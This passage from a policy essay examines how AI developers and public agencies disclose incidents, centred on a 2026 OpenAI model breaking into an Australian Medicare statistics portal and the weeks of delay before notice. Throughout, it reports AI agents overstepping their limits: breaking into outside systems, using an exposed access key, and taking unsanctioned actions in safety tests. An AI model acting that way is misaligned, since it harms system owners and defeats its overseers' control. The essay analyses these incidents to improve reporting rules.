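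Penalties have to be large enough to matter after allowing for the chance of escaping them. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh costs and benefits even when disclosure is compulsory. If a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of being caught, California's maximum of $1 million is an expected cost of $200,000, less than OpenAI spends in half a day on its search for incidents. Europe's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion, an expected cost of $60 million at the same odds. Managers would take a penalty of that size seriously, but without a duty to search for incidents, it would also give them more reason not to look.

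A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions, such as reporting an incident within 48 hours. This encourages disclosure by reducing its cost. In Verrecchia's model, halving that cost from 20 to 10 lowers the disclosure threshold from 40 to 20, and companies stay silent only below it. But a careless company could gain immunity just by reporting promptly. Lawmakers can limit this risk by barring anyone from using the report as evidence, while still letting victims sue over the conduct using their own records. Hugging Face had many such records. Victims who noticed nothing would need the facts from the developer, so the protection should depend on the developer telling them.

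California's confidentiality rule protects developers from bad publicity, but they still have to consider what the attorney general might do with the information they disclose.

Aviation protects individuals who report problems, as well as companies. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes identifying details, warns the industry about dangers, and publishes the reports. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate.

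The FAA tried running a reporting scheme itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA had the expertise to understand the reports and no power to punish anyone. An organisation that collects AI incident reports would also need relevant expertise and no power to punish, and it should not depend on developers for money or access to models.

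ASRS gives no immunity for accidents or crimes. An AI version with the same limits would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it could have taken reports from the OpenAI staff who saw agents on the internet in May and from those who handled the June alert. Someone outside the company could then have noticed that the two reports described related problems. The host would need permission to call the developer and would need to read reports within a day or so, since the breach began two weeks after the alert.

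Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. A detailed account of an unusual AI test might identify the team as well as the company. The host could publish only the technique and the countermeasure, or wait until several developers had reported similar events.

Confidential reports also can't replace compulsory ones. American airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents at once, even if their crews also report them confidentially to NASA. AI developers could have the same arrangement, with a short compulsory notice for any break-in at another organisation and a protected channel for near misses. Staff would then have somewhere to send a warning even if their managers decided to keep quiet.

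## How public agencies disclose, and the Medicare portal case

Public agencies conceal and delay bad news for their own reasons, even though several laws require them to release records. The fear of losing investors and customers, which leads firms to hide incidents, mostly doesn't apply to agencies, because they have no shares to sell and people who depend on a government service can't easily go elsewhere.

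On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a website where Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI and the Australian government each had to disclose the break-in, and the public heard about it on September 24. Outsiders can follow parts of the government's response almost hour by hour, but they know much less about what happened inside OpenAI.

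### How outsiders get an agency's papers

Freedom-of-information (FOI) laws let anyone ask a government agency for its documents. In a reply to Madgwick, a member of the public who had asked about a welfare scandal, Services Australia said that applicants have this right "with limited exceptions" and that it has 30 days to process a request. The agency can take longer if it has to consult third parties.

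These laws also cover some company papers, because a company's email becomes a government document once an official receives it. DISR (2026), a set of papers released by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources under FOI law, includes an email about OpenAI's plan to open an Australian office. The sender called it "commercially confidential". FOI law does not cover anything OpenAI's staff wrote to each other about the plan.

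Government auditors can examine an agency without being asked. In 2024, two years before the Medicare breach, the Australian National Audit Office reported publicly that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents were "partly effective" and that the agency had only partly put its incident procedures into practice. American federal agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate the agency they belong to and report to Congress as well as to its head. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research could study OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI set the scope.

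Legislatures can demand documents from ministers. The Australian Senate does this by passing an order for their production, which a minister may refuse by claiming "public interest immunity". Scarr, in *Senate Speech*, complained that the government had answered one such order, about its social media ban, with pages "covered in black ink" and wouldn't explain the legal basis. Scarr sits in opposition and had reason to make the refusal sound bad, but his complaint points to a real weakness in the process, because the government itself first decides what harm releasing its documents would do.

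### Why agencies still keep quiet

Ministers and senior officials can lose their jobs over a failure, and they rarely get much credit for preventing one. Political scientists call the resulting behaviour blame avoidance. A minister who can't stop bad news from coming out can still influence when it comes out and who announces it.

In March 2025, a contractor to the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT, exposing the data of up to 3,000 people. The authority announced this more than six months later, on a public holiday, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. The authority explained that staff were reviewing every row and wanted to contact each person accurately.

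The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows, so going through it took real work. Even so, the authority could have warned everyone who had applied to the flood programme and told them later whose data was in the file. Publishing on the holiday may have been a coincidence, but it is also a way to limit how many people read an announcement.

Agencies can lawfully withhold documents under exemptions in freedom of information (FOI) law. Since 2020, Services Australia has received 18 FOI requests for its privacy impact assessments, which examine how a project might endanger people's personal data. It refused 14, citing legal professional privilege, and granted only one, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Private companies use the same privilege to protect their internal investigations.

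A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee speed either. In another report, cited by IDM, the national auditor found that Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. The agency's performance improved afterwards. The public knows this because the auditor published it, whereas a private company could probably have kept the same record to itself.

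Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States that were subject to the same federal laws on air pollution or drinking water. The public facilities broke these laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them for it.

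Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to politics. A public utility may struggle to raise prices or taxes to pay for compliance, and a regulator that punishes another part of government can expect a political fight.

The study concerns pollution and water quality, so it is only indirect evidence about how agencies disclose incidents. Public and private facilities also differ in ways that are hard to adjust for completely. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that a reporting duty works better on an agency just because it is public.

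### The breach from both sides

The best source on the government's response is a set of almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on November 23, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists the main events in Australian time, so it dates the breach to June 19 rather than June 18, the date in other reports. The table combines that timeline with later statements by ministers.

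| Date, 2026 | OpenAI | Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An internal model enters the Medicare statistics portal | Notices nothing |
| August 12 | Security team has recorded the breach by this date | Still unaware |
| September 10 | Emails a public inbox at Services Australia at 2.42 am | Nobody notices the email |
| September 11 | Waits for a reply | Cybersecurity staff find the email at 2.12 pm |
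| September 14 | | Staff begin to check whether the flaw is real |
| September 15 | | Staff confirm the flaw |
| September 19 | | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach, nine days after the email |
| September 22 | Gives officials a technical briefing | Becomes confident about what the model did |
| September 24 | Sam Altman speaks to the Prime Minister by phone | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

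News of the breach took 97 days to reach the public. For up to 54 of those days, neither organisation seems to have known about it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and the government took the remaining 14 days.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that he agreed Services Australia might never have found it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

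Kwon said four weeks passed between the discovery and the email because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He said OpenAI had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and follow up with regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

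The email itself is the best argument for the new rule. After at least four weeks of checking, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the statement OpenAI published on September 28 listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI learned more after it wrote the email. The agency had therefore waited a month and still received an incorrect account. Whether credentials were taken is one of the things a victim most needs to know, because it has to replace any that were.

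If OpenAI had phoned on August 12 and said only that its model had been inside the server, Services Australia could have closed the portal and searched its own logs.

OpenAI's choice of address is partly defensible, because Services Australia created the inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and a security researcher who finds a flaw is supposed to use an address like that. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had broken in, and it knew other ways to reach the government. It had given the industry department a confidential briefing before announcing its Australian office and had offered a minister the chance to comment. In its September 28 statement, *How we will do better for Australia*, OpenAI conceded that it "should have handled our response better".

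Kwon's new rule, like Chris Lehane's promise to Singapore, sets no deadline. At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The claim is credible because Anthropic took three days to contact the victims of its own models in July, but it was easy to make about a competitor's case.

### Why the government took two more weeks

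Services Australia checks the inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The first delay lasted almost 36 hours, from early on a Thursday, when the email arrived, to Friday afternoon, when staff found it. Staff checking daily should have found it within 24 hours, so the agency seems to have either missed a check or overlooked the email.

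Staff began sorting the notice on Friday but, according to the timeline in the tabled papers, didn't start validating the flaw until Monday. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, so somebody could have started sooner. Some caution is reasonable because a public inbox presumably receives many mistaken or exaggerated claims, but this one came from OpenAI, concerned OpenAI's own conduct and included an offer of evidence.

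On Monday the agency's chief information security officer told other technology executives that staff were investigating "a potential vulnerability". This accurately described a fault in a website but left out the more alarming fact that an AI agent had already used it. OpenAI's responders had made a similar mistake in July, when they repaired a server and restarted the test that had damaged it.

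The agency took four days to investigate the breach and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes how the report then went from the national cyber security centre to a minister and on to Albanese.

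Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator also had to wait nine days to be told. They were among the people best able to judge what a break-in by an AI agent meant, and Services Australia could have called them on the first afternoon without involving the Prime Minister. The government's later review recommended clearer rules on when agencies must report and escalate incidents, which was an admission that the existing rules weren't good enough.

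The government waited the last five days partly for political reasons. According to the tabled papers, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, a concern with timing that blame avoidance would predict. But the government also had a practical reason to wait. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Gallagher said officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's briefing on September 22. By the time of the announcement, the government had closed the portal and moved its data.

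Ministers, like Kwon, said that they had wanted to know the facts first. Their delay did less damage than OpenAI's, which left Services Australia running a website with a vulnerability it didn't know about. The public was entitled to hear about the incident sooner but could hardly have acted on the news, because the agent had apparently taken no personal records.

### Whether Altman knew

HeadTopics reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September, about a week before OpenAI sent its email. HeadTopics is a digest compiled partly by software from other outlets' stories, so the date may not be reliable. If it is right, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach about three weeks before the meeting.

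One plausible explanation is that nobody had told Altman. OpenAI says its leaders didn't know about the agents' message board in July either, and its review was turning up many other cases. Știrile ProTV reports that Altman later admitted to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols. He could have meant that he hadn't heard, or he could have meant the choice of inbox.

The public timeline doesn't show whether Altman knew about the breach when he met the minister, because it covers when the security team knew but not whom the team told. Either answer would be embarrassing. If he knew, he kept a breach of a government system from the minister. If he didn't, OpenAI had still not fixed the problem of warnings failing to reach its leaders, six weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It would help if staff preparing an executive to meet a government checked the list of open incidents for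 that country.

### What the public can read about each side

An outsider can look up the minute Services Australia staff found the email, what the security chief told his colleagues and how long each step took. In OpenAI's case, the public has a date by which the security team had recorded the breach and an explanation Kwon gave two months later. OpenAI hasn't published its deliberations between August 12 and September 10, so nobody outside the company knows who decided to wait, whether anyone argued for calling sooner, what the lawyers advised or who chose the inbox.

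This difference makes the agency look worse than it may deserve. Readers can examine a missed inbox check because the government released the times. OpenAI may have made several similar mistakes during its four weeks, or had a sensible debate that a cautious person lost, but readers see only a single gap in the record.

The government has been much less open about its own conclusions. It commissioned a "rapid review" in September and published 18 recommendations on November 10, but withheld the report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles nonetheless said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections". Some of the report may well be dangerous to publish, but when a minister cites a flattering finding from it, the public has to take the rest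 on trust, much as it does when companies summarise their own investigations.

The review wasn't independent either. The Prime Minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an unsigned Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the official release. Services Australia had information that the reviewers needed, but it could have supplied that as a witness without helping to run the review. In the same release, ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". HeadTopics reports that journalists had no chance to read the details before they questioned Albanese.

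The government's first public account also turned out to be too reassuring. OpenAI's models had visited the websites of three other Australian public bodies, and on September 24 Marles said those visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and to involve only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later OpenAI said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible.

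### A public body that published quickly

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed on August 4 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests. Sibenco writes in a commentary on that summer's incidents that this was five days after Anthropic's disclosure. The tests reportedly took place between July 25 and 28. If so, the institute published within about ten days, compared with 97 days for the Medicare breach.

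Public status doesn't explain this well, because the New South Wales authority is also public and took more than half a year. The institute also wasn't clearly faster than the private developers' fastest disclosures, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both gone public in July within a week of finding their models' break-ins.

Disclosure was probably less risky for the institute than for a developer. The institute has no customers to lose, and it could share the blame with Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 was the model that misbehaved. It also published after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted similar events, when another admission would attract less attention. Google had the same advantage of timing but stayed silent for another six weeks, so low embarrassment can't fully explain the institute's disclosure.

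The institute's mission seems to matter most. Its job is to find and report dangerous things that models do, so an agent that breaks the rules of a test gives it a finding to publish. A break-in only embarrasses Services Australia, whose job is to pay benefits and run Medicare. For a developer, the same event is both a research result and evidence that its product is unsafe.

One disclosure isn't enough to distinguish these explanations with confidence. A harder test would be an incident in which the institute's own staff made the mistake and an outsider suffered serious damage. Ministers would then have something to lose, and the institute might behave more like an ordinary agency.

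### What outsiders can demand from a developer

Freedom of information laws don't cover OpenAI, so outsiders have to rely on investigators, courts and politicians. By late August, 15 American states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it, The Next Web reported. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

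| Lever | Step taken in 2026 | What the public might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Demand to preserve documents | 15 states, by late August | Nothing directly, but the evidence survives |
| State subpoena | Alabama, by late August | Whatever the state later files in court or releases |
| Senate inquiry | Hawley, early September | Letters, and testimony if there is a hearing |
| FTC inquiry | Confirmed on September 30 | Little until the FTC brings a case or settles one |
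| State lawsuit | California, November 16 | Evidence that either side uses in open court |

These powers are stronger than an FOI request in one respect, because a company that defies a subpoena can be taken to court. But the documents go to the investigators, and the public sees them only if a case goes far enough. California's lawsuit is the most likely of the five to put internal messages on the public record, but a settlement could keep most of them private. In December 2026, OpenAI's deliberations over the Medicare notice were still secret.

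All five levers are American, and the three tied to a specific event mostly concern the Hugging Face breach. Australia has less power than the United States over a company based in San Francisco. Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent Kwon instead. Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company, but he couldn't say first-hand what Altman had known when meeting Marles.

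The Australian police haven't opened an investigation. According to HeadTopics, they told the inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime. The government could have done so, since the model had entered a government system. Albanese had said in September that the review would consider whether OpenAI could face charges, so it is odd that apparently nobody made a formal report.

Australia had faced the same problem in 2022, when thieves stole customer records, some with Medicare numbers, from the telecoms company Optus. Services Australia wrote to Optus on September 27 asking who was affected, so it could protect their accounts. Days later it was still waiting, according to iTnews' *Services Australia struggles to gauge exposure to Optus data breach*. The government's emergency powers were little help because they applied only while an attack was in progress. Clare O'Neil, then cyber security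 minister, said the laws were "absolutely no use when we needed them".

Four years later, The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they had discretion over whether to notify Australia. They said they would welcome a legal duty, which the government plans to introduce in 2027. Such a duty would constrain them, since OpenAI would have missed almost any deadline a legislature might choose. But they also benefit from Australia's goodwill, as OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney.

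### What ownership changes

A developer's managers worry about customers, investors and lawsuits, while a minister worries about voters and the opposition. Both have reason to delay disclosure, control the announcement and describe the damage as minor. Ownership affects how well penalties work, however. A large fine can hurt a company's owners, but taxpayers pay a public agency's fine, and Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that regulators hesitate to fine agencies. An embarrassing audit or a hostile committee hearing may deter agencies better.

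Differences in what the public learns about incidents at public agencies and at AI developers come mostly from rules, which legislators could change for either group. Services Australia's emails became public because a senator asked for them and the minister tabled them. Legislatures can also protect secrecy, as California's did when it exempted developers' incident reports from public records requests.

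Applying all of FOI law to AI developers would be excessive, because competitors would use it to look for trade secrets and thieves would use it to look for security weaknesses. A narrower rule could cover incidents in which a developer's model enters somebody else's system. The developer would have to give an independent investigator a dated record of who first noticed the incident, who decided when to notify the victim, and why. The investigator would publish the record without names or technical details that could help an attacker. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make firms publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what the agent did. That would help other developers understand the agents, but it wouldn't explain why the people in charge of them said nothing for a month.

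The same investigator should also examine the receiving agency, so that the agency has no part in reviewing itself. Australians could then read about what happened inside OpenAI between August 12 and September 10 as easily as they can read about the Services Australia inbox.
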